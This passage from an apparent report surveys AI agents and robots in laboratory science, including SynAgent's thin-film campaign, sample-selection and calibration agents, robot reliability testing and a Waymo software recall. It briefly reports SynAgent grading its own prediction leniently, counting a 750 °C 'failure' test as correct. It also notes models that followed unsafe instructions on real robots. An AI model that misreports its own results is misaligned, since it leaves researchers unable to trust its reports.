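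Saving time was the main motive. Zhantao Chen of the University of Texas, one of the researchers, began the project to avoid the tedium of aligning crystals, according to the Texas Materials Institute notice *Zhantao Chen publishes new article on AI assisted tool*. Bansil says that many X-ray sources have more applicants than they can serve, and that scientists spend a good part of their beam time on alignment. *EAA* (2026), a paper on another beamline agent, mentions tuning the optics and searching for interesting features as similar chores. An agent that aligns crystals at human speed would save scientists work, but the facility could fit in more experiments only if the agent were faster than people or made fewer mistakes.

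### Eighteen films of lithium cobalt oxide

The agent system SynAgent controlled both how the samples were made and how they were analysed. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (September 2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues reported using it at the University of Tokyo to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. In a well-ordered crystal of this oxide, sheets of lithium alternate with sheets of cobalt.

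As with the A-Lab's powders, this order produces an extra X-ray peak, here called 003. The peak disappears if the lithium and cobalt mix at random, while another peak, 006, remains. The 003 peak is easy to see because lithium has only 3 electrons and cobalt has 27. The agent aimed to maximise the strength of the 003 peak divided by that of the 006 peak.

The laboratory makes a film by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a solid target and the atoms settle on a heated sapphire wafer. Each deposition takes an hour and a half. Robots then move the film to an X-ray diffractometer and an electron microscope. The researchers fixed the power, gas pressure and deposition time, and set a limit of 18 films. SynAgent could choose only the temperature, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10, which gave it 56 options.

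SynAgent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, started without any analysis software. After the first film, it wrote a program to find the two peaks and calculate their ratio. Without being asked, it also wrote a second program to count and measure bright particles in the microscope image. Both programs' results matched manual analysis of the same data, and SynAgent used the programs unchanged for the other 17 films.

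SynAgent kept a written account of how temperature affects growth and revised it after every film. Before each deposition, it had to state which claim it was testing and predict the ratio. It alternated between temperatures where the account implied success and temperatures where it implied failure. Language models tend to stick with their first guess, and testing only the expected successes might never reveal errors in the predicted failures.

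| Films | Temperature, °C | Expected result | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Success | 0.001 |
| 2 | 700 | Failure | 35.6 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 710, 720, 730, 740 | Success | 31.8 to 35.5 |
| 4, 6, 8, 12 | 400, 250, 500, 320 | Failure | 0.001 to 0.081 |
| 10 | 650 | Failure | 54.9 |
| 11, 13, 15, 17 | 660, 670, 680, 690 | Success | 55.0 to 61.6 |
| 14 | 750 | Failure, but with a predicted ratio of 34 | 40.9 |
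| 16, 18 | 620, 630 | Failure | 0.001 |

SynAgent first assumed that the best temperature would be close to 600 °C. When the film made at that temperature showed almost no order, it concluded that 600 °C was too hot, perhaps because lithium was evaporating. It then tested 700 °C, predicting that this would fail too, but the film was well ordered. SynAgent inferred that crystals form only above a threshold between 600 and 700 °C.

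Over the next seven films, SynAgent found similar results up to 740 °C and confirmed that growth failed at 500 °C and below. By then it placed the threshold close to 700 °C, so it predicted a ratio of 0.2 at 650 °C. The measured ratio was 54.9, the best so far. Four more films between 660 and 690 °C did at least as well, with the highest ratio at 670 °C, and two at 620 and 630 °C failed completely. SynAgent therefore put the best growth window at 650 to 690 °C and the threshold between 630 and 650 °C.

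### The value of knowing what fails

An earlier campaign in the same laboratory used Bayesian optimisation for this task and also found the best temperature. That method gives researchers the best condition and the measurements. SynAgent also provided a written description of four temperature regions and identified the films that supported each claim.

A map is useful because equipment differs between laboratories. Suppose another laboratory's heater reads 40 degrees too high. If its staff set it to the best temperature, 670 °C, the wafer is only at 630 °C and the film fails. Staff who know only the best recipe can't tell whether to raise or lower the temperature. The map shows that films grown below the window have almost no order, while those grown above it, up to 750 °C, still reach more than half of the best ratio. A film with no order was therefore probably too cold, so it makes sense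 to turn the heater up.

The drawback is that some films do little to improve the recipe. Six of the 18 confirmed that growth fails at low temperatures, and four of those were at least 150 degrees below the window. A chemist who only wanted a good film would probably have tried other conditions instead.

The two largest improvements both came from conditions predicted to fail, but the experiment does not prove that SynAgent needed this rule to find them. Bayesian optimisation also favours uncertain conditions, and it might well have tested a large gap next to several good results. Takahara and colleagues did not rerun the two methods with equal budgets. They also tried each temperature only once, so the differences within the window may just be ordinary variation between films. The evidence that 650 °C works and 630 °C does not is much stronger than the evidence for choosing 670 °C over 660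 °C.

SynAgent also judged its own predictions, sometimes leniently. Its 750 °C run was supposed to test a failure, but it predicted a ratio of 34, close to the 34.8 it had earlier counted as a success. It then measured 40.9 and marked the prediction as correct.

SynAgent's explanations are less certain than its map. It first interpreted the bright particles as a sign of failed growth, but they also covered 4.6% of the excellent film made at 650 °C. The microscope showed the particles' shape but not their composition, so SynAgent could not identify them. Testing its explanations would require a chemical measurement that the campaign did not include.

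No person intervened during the 18 runs, so this was a closed loop as this report uses the term, unlike the yeast study or the GPT-5 experiment. But it was an easy case because only one setting could be adjusted. Adding a choice of 20 gas pressures would create 1,120 combinations, and 18 films could not map the failures nearly as thoroughly.

### Choosing which samples to analyse

An agent at the University of Toronto chose what to measure from a set of reactions that people had already carried out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a search for the best oxidant for turning a simple compound, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, making 28 wells in total. Chemists reviewed the plan, pipetted the ingredients by hand, left the plate to react for 16 hours and filtered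 the products.

The instrument combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. A pump pushes each sample through a packed column, which slows some molecules more than others, so different substances come out at different times. One detector measures the light they absorb, and another measures the mass of their ions. The dye has a mass of 210 and usually picks up a proton, so the agent looked for an ion at 211.

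People set the limits on the measurement method, the wells and the number of injections, and separate software enforced those limits. Within them, the agent submitted samples, interpreted the signals and ranked the oxidants. In one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The best wells from three other systems gave 7% to 8% as much dye, too close together to rank, and the remaining two systems gave about 1% or less. Two of the three middling systems used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye, so a program that ranked recipes by how much starting material had disappeared would have ranked them too high.

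The manufacturer's software, which integrates the peaks by fixed rules, put the same well first and reproduced the main ranking. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye. The researchers also made the dye by a known method, and it gave the same signals. This direct comparison with a known sample is stronger confirmation than the A-Lab had for most of its powders. The agent also flagged two wells as probable failed transfers and a third as a poor sample, and the chemists agreed about the failures.

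All these checks concern the measurement, but each recipe had only one well. The dye signal was 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the maximum at half, one, two and four equivalents of permanganate. The manufacturer's software also found the dip at two equivalents, so the agent probably read the wells correctly, but a pipetting or filtering error could have caused the dip. The researchers would need to prepare the wells again to find out whether four equivalents is the best amount.

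### How good were the agent's choices?

A researcher had told the agent to measure every well, so the real campaign could not test its ability to choose among them. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the instrument with a program that returned the stored data for whichever well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with Claude Opus 5, allowing 1 to 28 injections in each. The agent never found the best well with one or two injections, found it in two campaigns out of three with four, and always found it with eight or more.

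The agent typically measured the best of the 28 wells at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves almost two hours of instrument time, while the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, however, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until the 21st injection.

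Random order is an easy method to beat, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores the layout of the plate. A simple script could measure each of the six oxidants once at the same strength, then try the other three strengths of whichever did best. On this plate, permanganate wins at every strength, so the script would always pick the right oxidant. One time in four it would start with the best strength and reach the best well after 3.5 injections on average. Otherwise it would reach it at the seventh, eighth or ninth injection. The overall average is

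0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.9,

or about the same as the agent's. The script would need nine injections to be sure of finding the best well, and the agent succeeded in all three of its campaigns with eight, but three campaigns are too few to show a real advantage.

Agents may be more useful for data that a script cannot handle. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) used a conventional program to extract a measure of optical quality from 203 spectra, and the program failed on 20. Their agent kept the 183 successful results and examined the failures. It recovered 16 by adjusting the program's parameters within set limits and rejected the other four because the data did not support a reliable value. The program, which gives the same answer every time, does the calculation, and the language model handles only the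 exceptions.

The Toronto system's agent could choose which well to measure but could not prepare a new reaction in response to the result. Liu and colleagues plan to let it choose the next condition, which a person or an approved machine would then prepare.

### Calibrating quantum processors

Quantum processors need similar work on a larger scale. Each qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, responds properly only to pulses of the right frequency, strength and length, and engineers must find these values by experiment. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) developed an agent in Beijing to do this. Experts guided it on a one-qubit device and helped it with unfamiliar errors on a 16-qubit device. The agent stored what worked as written procedures with tests for accepting a result. For example, it could save a new setting only if the fitted curve explained more than 90%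 of the variation in the data.

The agent then calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a larger processor in 4.7 hours without help, four to five times faster than the experts, who calibrated all 112. On a 16-qubit subset, it agreed with them on 14. But it did not finely tune the magnetic setting at which each qubit is least sensitive to noise, which may partly explain its speed. It measured a median of 7.9 microseconds for how long the qubits keep their phase, which they need for calculation, compared with 14.4 for the experts.

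### What stops an agent moving to another instrument

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, used an agent to maintain a processor that holds individual atoms in laser beams. The processor needs repeated recalibration because its equipment drifts. Over 90 days the agent carried out more than 850 tasks, some of them complete rounds of maintenance and others single checks, while researchers gave it instructions and supervised it. This shows that the system can keep working for months, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether it worked faster or made better decisions than people.

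Small calibration errors can change a scientific conclusion. In an X-ray experiment, software calculates the spacing of atoms partly from the distance between the sample and the detector. At small angles, a 1% error in that distance changes the calculated spacing by about 1%, as large as the difference in spacing between magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, in which one scientist directed a team of agents mapping films of nanoparticles. The sessions were weeks apart, so the team had to recalibrate. The scientist supplied a nominal detector distance, and an agent used a reference material to show that it was inaccurate.

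An agent can also be wrong about what its equipment is doing. At Brookhaven, the team set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and one agent confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed on a plot that the points were still 0.05 millimetres apart, and another agent corrected the code. As with the clogged feeder, the experiment that ran differed from the one requested, and checking the command again would not have revealed the difference.

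Differences in apparatus limit how much of an agent's software and results can be reused. The Beijing calibration agent could reuse its decision procedures on the 112-qubit processor, which had the same basic design as the 16-qubit one, but other hardware needs changes to the low-level control scripts. Guo and colleagues needed new procedures to adapt the same approach to atoms, and they expect other kinds of quantum computer to need their own tests for a good result. SynAgent's growth window applies to one sputtering chamber at one power and pressure, so another laboratory could copy the software in minutes but would still have to find its own window.

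Agents can reduce the work of adapting to an instrument. Setting up a basic autonomous experiment at the Brookhaven beamline used to take about six hours and usually required three experts. Luthra and colleagues estimate that one scientist can now do it in about an hour, once the agents have been connected to the beamline. When the scientist changed the goal or the search method during a session, the first new measurement typically followed 22 minutes later. Previously, complex changes sometimes had to wait months for the next session. These figures come from one beamline and one scientist, so they do not show how long a first installation elsewhere would take.

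Scarce beam time also limits how agents can learn. A coding agent can try a thousand versions of a program at once, but a beamline usually measures one sample at a time. More agents speed up the analysis without producing more measurements, and a facility with a long waiting list is unlikely to give an agent much time to practise.

Measurement can alter the sample, as when X-rays damage a delicate material, and some samples change on their own during the experiment. An agent therefore cannot always undo a poor choice and try another, and researchers cannot compare two agents on exactly the same fresh sample. Liu and colleagues could replay their experiment only because they had already measured the whole plate. Agents could practise on a simulator, but it would have to reproduce the drift, stuck motors and damaged samples that make the real instrument difficult to run.

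## General-purpose robots at the bench and on automated test stations

The AI agents in the last section controlled instruments through software, but people often prepared the samples by hand. A robot that can use ordinary laboratory equipment could do this work without anyone rebuilding the laboratory. Robots can now open drawers, unscrew caps and pour liquids, but they fail too often to complete a long experiment alone. Engineers need thousands of trials to find and fix these failures, so they have begun to automate the testing.

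### Why most automated laboratories do fixed tasks

Most laboratory robots move between positions that an engineer has stored in advance. An arm can load the same instrument thousands of times this way, but it will miss if somebody moves the instrument by a centimetre. *Position* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing automation as "largely pre-scripted, brittle, and task-specific".

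Differences in software make it harder to change the equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some centrifuges are set by speed in revolutions per minute, and others by the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity. The conversion depends on the size of the rotor. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, the force is about 1,000 times gravity on a sample 10 centimetres from the axis, but 1,500 times gravity at 15 centimetres. Engineers have to deal with details like this for every instrument they connect.

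A general-purpose robot would use the same doors, drawers and buttons as people. A laboratory could then automate a new experiment with equipment it already owns, and its staff could use the instruments when the robot was not using them. The laboratory would also be freer to choose instruments than customers of a remote service like Ginkgo's, who can use only those the company has connected.

### Liverpool's mobile robot chemist

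*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how chemists at the University of Liverpool put a robot arm on a wheeled base and let it move around a laboratory. In the eight-day search mentioned earlier, the robot looked for a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water, with light as the energy source. The main ingredient was a polymer, and Chemistry World lists the possible additives as three dyes, two surfactants and three salts. The ten variables gave more than 98 million possible experiments.

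The robot weighed out the catalyst, dispensed the liquids, exposed the vials to light and took them to an instrument that measured the hydrogen. Bayesian optimisation chose each batch of recipes. After 688 experiments, the best mixtures were six times as active as the first ones. According to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, the robot worked for 172 of the run's 192 hours.

Setting up the system took about two years, according to ChemistryViews, far longer than the search, although the team expected other laboratories to be able to adopt the methods much faster. Benjamin Burger, who built and programmed the robot, considered reliability the biggest challenge, because the robot had to make thousands of delicate movements over several days.

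The first system could do only one kind of chemistry and measured only one number, which it tried to maximise, but the group's next system handled more varied reactions. Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, used mobile robots to carry samples from an automated synthesis machine to two instruments elsewhere in the laboratory. One combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, like the instrument in Toronto. The other was a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which gives information about how the atoms in a molecule are connected. The only physical change to the equipment was a motorised door on the synthesis machine, and people could still use both instruments between the robots' measurements.

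In one campaign lasting almost four days, the system tried to make six compounds. Software judged five of the reactions successful, using rules that chemists had written beforehand. The system then repeated those five on a larger scale, where all of them worked again, and used the products in further reactions. People chose the chemistry and restocked the ingredients.

A chemist who inspected the data found one mistake. In the final stage, a product had rearranged to form an extra ring. It had exactly the same mass as the intended product, and the rules for that stage used only chromatography and mass. The NMR data showed the difference, and X-ray crystallography confirmed it.

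### Learning movements from demonstrations

A robot that learns to respond to what its cameras show might not need stored positions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pour the liquid into the beaker", and produces a short sequence of arm movements. After the arm has moved, the model uses new images to produce the next sequence. Researchers train these models largely on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling the arm remotely.

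Most of the recordings come from homes and tabletops, where there are few pipettes or centrifuges. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, therefore generated laboratory demonstrations in simulation and used them to train a model. They then recorded 50 real demonstrations of each of four tasks and tested the model on those tasks with a real robot arm. In these demonstrations, objects were placed at random within a five-centimetre square. The tests also used positions outside that square and sometimes added unrelated objects to the bench. The table gives the success rate over 50 trials of each task in each setting.

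| Task | Familiar positions, clear bench | Familiar positions, clutter | New positions, clear bench | New positions, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, shake and put down a liquid | 92 | 86 | 84 | 80 |
| Pick up, pour and put down a liquid | 86 | 78 | 76 | 72 |
| Place a vessel on a stirrer and switch it on | 88 | 80 | 80 | 74 |
| Insert and remove a funnel | 80 | 76 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 86.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

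These are some of the best-documented results for such models at a real laboratory bench. Two competing models did about as well, averaging 87.0% and 85.0% in the easiest setting and 75.5% and 71.5% in the hardest. With only 50 trials, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so most differences between models on single tasks could be due to chance.

Pouring suffered most from clutter and new positions. A robot has to tilt the vessel far enough to pour without spilling, and the model gets no direct information about the liquid level. In simulated tests, the robot typically failed by letting go of a vessel too early or tilting it to the wrong angle.

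Glassware also causes trouble before the robot touches it. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which describes a robot system for biology, notes that tubes and bottles are hard for software to locate consistently because they are often transparent, reflective or nearly featureless. *RoboChemist* (2025) breaks down 20 failures of a chemistry robot that is guided by marks on the camera image showing it where to act. The most common cause was a mark put in the wrong place when the bench was cluttered.

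The four tasks did not test accurate handling of small volumes. Ren and colleagues scored each pour as a success or failure and did not report how much liquid was transferred. A drop left on the lip of a beaker hardly matters in such a task, but a drop is about 50 microlitres, more than twice the volume in each well of the GPT-5 protein experiment. Ren and colleagues class pipetting as a higher level of skill than their model has shown.

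### An experiment with two robot arms

In *Embodied Science Agents*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used learned movements in a complete experiment. Their system looked for the best way to remove a red dye from water with an electric current. It could vary the acidity, voltage, air supply, stirring speed and salt concentration, which gave more than 200 million combinations. One arm lowered a pH probe into the beaker, while the other fetched, cleaned and placed the electrode. The software chose from a set of separately trained skills, such as "insert electrode", rather than using one model for everything.

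The first five rounds sampled the design space broadly, and Bayesian optimisation chose the next ten. The system ran as a closed loop for about 45 hours, without human intervention. The share of light passing through the treated water began at about 82% and was still below 90% after round 14. It rose to 99.7% in the fifteenth and final round, which corresponds to 98.5% less dye than in the first round.

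The campaign ended there, so the claimed optimum rests on a single run. A real improvement is more likely than a misplaced probe or a faulty reading, but a few repeats at the same settings would have helped rule out such errors. The evidence for flexible handling is also limited. Chen and colleagues show the robot moving an electrode rack and inserting the electrode from three starting positions, which shows that it can adapt but doesn't give a useful estimate of how often it fails.

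### Writing a program for each laboratory

A coding agent can also control a robot by writing a program rather than producing movements directly. It runs the program, examines the camera images and sensor readings, and revises the code.

*WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo et al., 2026) compared the two approaches in two Japanese laboratories. A vision-language-action model trained on 25 demonstrations of removing a bottle cap in the first laboratory worked there but failed in the second, where the gripper, cameras, lighting and bench colour were different. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol removed the cap in both.

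In the second laboratory, the agent wrote a program that found the cap by looking for white above the bottle's magenta liquid. It moved the arm slightly in three directions and used the changes in the image to work out how to line the gripper up with the cap. The gripper missed the cap three times, which the agent detected because the jaws closed as far as commanded with almost no resistance. The agent then turned the arm and tried again, and the jaws stopped at 68% of full opening instead of the commanded 50%. After three twists and a short lift, the agent confirmed that it had the cap. Getting that far took 49 minutes.

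The comparison gave the agent an advantage, because it could experiment on site while the other model received no training in the second laboratory. The agent opened an incubator door in the first laboratory after many revisions, but in the second it could not align the gripper reliably and stopped before touching the door. Oikawa and colleagues ran only one adaptation for each task in each laboratory, so it is unknown how often the process would work if repeated from the start.

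Once the agent has a working program, it doesn't have to solve the whole problem again. In the first laboratory, opening the incubator a second time took it three and a half minutes. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system built around this idea, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its agent builds a digital model of the laboratory from photographs and equipment documents, plans movements in it and refines them on the real robot. Reasoning through every movement was too slow for chemistry, so the agent saves each successful procedure as an ordinary program and steps in again only when something unexpected happens.

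One task was to load samples into a liquid chromatograph built for people to use. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull out a drawer without forcing it and place a plate in a holder with less than a millimetre to spare. The whole transfer took 32 robot actions. In another test, the agent found that a machine had no holder for a vial. The agent designed one and sent the design to a 3D printer, and a robot arm then collected the part and pressed it into the machine.

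Bai and colleagues also used the system to make light-emitting particles called quantum dots. The agent ran 236 commands on a liquid-handling machine and 19 stages of robotic plate handling, then measured the samples for eight hours. People prepared the starting solutions, supplied information about the laboratory and approved the plan. The agent set up and carried out the procedure but did not use the results to choose another batch, so the experiment does not show that it could direct a research campaign.

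People also had to step in when the equipment gave the agent too little information. Some devices failed without an error message, and in another experiment a person had to help set a needle's depth because the cameras could not show it. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system needs less help as it gains experience. They also cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Limits on speed and force therefore have to work even when the model gives a bad command.

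### Why 99% is not enough

A success rate that is high enough for one movement can be too low for a long experiment. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the robot would complete all 32 actions for loading the chromatograph 72% of the time, and a 100-step procedure only 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of finishing 100 steps, it would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, per step.

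Catching and repairing mistakes lets a robot finish many more runs. If a robot succeeds at 99% of steps and detects and repairs 90% of its failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the robot finishes 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of its 100-step runs.

The funnel task gives a rough idea of how reliable learned robots are now. In the easiest setting, the robot completed the four-step task 80% of the time. If all four steps are equally difficult, each one succeeds about 94.6% of the time.

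| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | If 90% of failures are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 94.6% | 0.4% | 58% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 95% | 99.5% |

At today's success rates, recovering from failures better could therefore help more than a large improvement in the robot's movements. A robot that succeeds 94.6% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its failures would finish more long procedures than one that succeeds 99% of the time and repairs none.

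Repairing 90% of failures is difficult, though. The robot has to detect the failure, identify what went wrong and still be able to correct it. A gripper that closes on nothing can try again, but spilled reagent can't be recovered, and a contaminated sample may look normal. *LabRobFail* (2026) describes a model that examines failures in a chemistry laboratory and suggests corrections in words. A table then maps some of these to robot movements, but others are too general to convert directly.

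Failures are also not really independent. If someone knocks a camera, the robot may fail at every later step, and repeating the same movement will not help. Undetected failures, like the clogged feeder, can be worse than obvious ones because the experiment continues.

Showing that a robot has reached the required reliability takes a lot of testing. Even a robot that never failed would need about 6,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that its success rate for a step was at least 99.95%. The bench would have to be reset between trials, which is more work than most researchers would want to do.

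### Automating the collection and testing

Embodied testing is meant to remove this work. An early step was AutoRT, a system for collecting robot data in office buildings that Google DeepMind described in 2024. A vision-language model describes the objects a robot can see, and a language model suggests tasks the robot could do with them. The system rejects unsafe or unsuitable tasks, then assigns the rest to a learned control program, a fixed script or a person operating the robot remotely. It collected about 77,000 trials using more than 20 robots.

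AutoRT produces varied examples for training, but comparing two control programs requires repeating the same task many times from similar starting positions. People usually watch each attempt, record whether it succeeded and put everything back. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues note in *AutoEval* (2025) that one thorough comparison of robot models took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work.

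Their AutoEval system does these jobs automatically. Each test station has an inexpensive robot arm, a camera and a small scene, such as a drawer or a toy sink. Researchers can submit a control program, usually called a policy, over the internet. The station runs each trial as follows.

1. The policy under test tries the task, for example opening the drawer.
2. A vision-language model looks at the final image and decides whether the drawer is open.
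3. A second policy returns the drawer to a suitable starting position.
4. Another model checks the reset, and the station tries again if the reset failed.
5. If repeated attempts fail, the station sends a message to a person.

Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. To teach the station to recognise success, researchers collect about 1,000 images, which takes less than ten minutes. To teach it to reset the scene, they record about 100 demonstrations, which takes less than two hours.

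Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, including moving a plastic aubergine and folding a cloth. They compared the station's scores with scores from tests run by people, using 50 trials for each policy and task. The average correlation was 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. To check the station's ranking, they compared each policy with those the station had wrongly placed above or below it, and found the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged only 1.5 percentage points across the policies.

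In a 24-hour test, one station completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each intervention takes about a minute and that a person would need about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. The station is slightly slower than a person but can run through the night.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 85%. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual estimate of the number of trials needed for each is

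n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the policies are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 80% and 85%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 trials of each policy. An AutoEval station could run all 1,800 trials in a little over two days if somebody responded promptly when it needed help. A person running them would need about 34 hours of continuous work.

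With 50 trials per policy, as in Ren's study, a better policy would have to succeed about 97% of the time for researchers to have the same chance of distinguishing it from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Small tests can detect large advances but will miss most of the modest improvements engineers make from week to week.

Running more trials does not correct a bias in how the test is scored. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of the aubergine task, they found three in which the station had recorded a failure as a success. Such errors would raise the score by six percentage points, more than the difference in the example above. The comparison is still fair if the errors raise both policies' scores equally, but one policy's failures may be more easily recorded as successes. People can check for this by reviewing a sample of the recordings.

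The robot's performance can also change during a long test. After about eight hours of continuous use, its motors overheated and its scores began to fall. Zhou and colleagues now pause the station for 20 minutes every six hours. Alternating between the two policies would also make sense, so that neither gets all its trials when the motors are hot.

### How well simulation predicts real performance

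Simulation avoids worn motors and manual resets. A computer can run many copies of a scene at once, and a dropped beaker does no damage. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 virtual laboratories from nearly 3,000 objects, varying the lighting, cameras, clutter and positions so that the model would not depend on one scene. *MATTERIX* (2026) simulates other chemistry tasks, such as putting a beaker in a fume hood, inserting vials into a rack and pouring a fluid.

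A simulated robot and a real one can still behave differently, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. A simulation may have slightly wrong friction, ignore motor delays or produce cleaner images than a real camera. Liquids and cloth are especially hard to simulate. In the software that Ren's group used to generate demonstrations, a coloured shape represents the liquid and moves to the second vessel when the program counts the pour as successful. A robot can practise the arm movement this way, but it cannot learn much about drips or splashes.

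Zhou and colleagues tested how well simulation predicts real results. They used SIMPLER, which reproduces real robot scenes in detail, to simulate their sink and drawer, but could not include the cloth task because the simulator did not support soft objects. Its predictions were good for opening the drawer but unreliable overall. One policy usually succeeded at putting the aubergine in the real sink but did very badly in simulation, so an engineer who relied on the simulation would have wrongly rejected it.

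They also tried comparing a policy's predicted movements with recorded demonstrations, without running the policy. The scores were misleading for ranking policies because they correlated negatively with real performance. A robot can succeed with movements that differ from the recording, and it can match the recording closely but fail because a small error makes it miss the handle.

Ren's results point to a similar problem in the laboratory. In simulation, their model succeeded in 71.1% of trials, compared with 52.4% for a competitor, π0.5. On the real robot, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points in the easiest setting and never more than 3.5. Changing the scene lowered their model's average by about one point in simulation, but new positions and clutter lowered it by 12.5 points on the real bench. The simulated and real tests used different tasks, and the models had extra training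 for the real ones, so these figures don't directly measure the gap between simulated and real performance. But they suggest that simulation can identify a strong model without predicting how large its advantage will be on a real robot or how well it will work on a messy bench.

Simulation is more dependable for moving a robot through open space than for handling objects. Bai and colleagues found that movements through open space often worked directly on the real robot, but grasping and inserting objects needed further trials because an error of a millimetre could make them fail. It is therefore sensible to use simulation to plan routes and reject policies that cause collisions with the furniture, and to use the limited robot time for contact with real objects.

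### What people still have to judge

Robots can now run many tests of simple tabletop tasks without supervision, if a camera can detect success and the robot can reset the scene. People choose the tasks, provide the examples and deal with rare breakdowns. Some systems also use the test results to improve the robot's policy. Oikawa and colleagues describe one called ENPIRE, in which coding agents improved robots' performance at tasks such as inserting pins and cutting cable ties. People first had to help set up the resets and success checks.

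Other tests still need more human judgement. AutoEval records only success or failure, so a researcher who wants to know whether a movement was clumsy or nearly successful has to watch the video. It also cannot vary lighting, camera angle or clutter in a controlled way. Zhou and colleagues expect robots that move around a room to be harder to reset. In *Long-Term Memory for VLA-based Agents in Open-World Task Execution* (2026), human experts verified which parts of each of the chemistry robot's procedures had succeeded.

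Laboratory tasks are harder to reset than opening a drawer. After a pour, the robot has to empty and clean the vessels, and after a reaction it needs fresh ingredients. *Pipette* (2026), which presents a set of simulated biology tasks, lists the cost of collecting real data among its reasons for using simulation, along with transparent equipment, small targets and cramped workspaces.

The definition of success also has to match the needs of the experiment. A camera can show that liquid has reached the second beaker but not exactly how much, so a fixed machine that delivers the right volume every time may provide better evidence than a more adaptable robot.

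In a pouring test, a balance under the receiving beaker could measure the amount automatically, and a pump could return the liquid to the first vessel. If each pour used 10 millilitres of water, 900 trials would need only nine litres even without recycling. Water would be a poor substitute for a thick syrup or a solvent that evaporates quickly, so the robot would still need some trials with the liquids it would handle in the lab.

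## Driverless cars and learning from deployment

A test station can repeat one robot task hundreds of times, but engineers can't anticipate every situation a car will meet on a city street. The decisive evidence about driverless cars therefore comes from ordinary use. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its fleet is a deployment platform, meaning that it produces evidence while providing a service.

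### From an incident to an update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. Waymo had to explain the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its account, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives dates for most steps of the company's development cycle.

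The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no problems around school buses until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes led a car waiting behind a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October engineers looked into a rise in such events, found the cause and changed the software. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the change without waiting for the next scheduled update. After validation tests, Waymo installed it on the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The cars had hit nobody, but police and local authorities had issued 12 citations.

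Much of the testing between a diagnosis and a release takes place in simulation. A car records the position and speed of everything around it, so engineers can rebuild the scene and put different software in control. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the use of this method on drives with a trained operator aboard. When the operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover, and it counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. The method has its own sim-to-real gap. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted, so a model has to supply the reaction.

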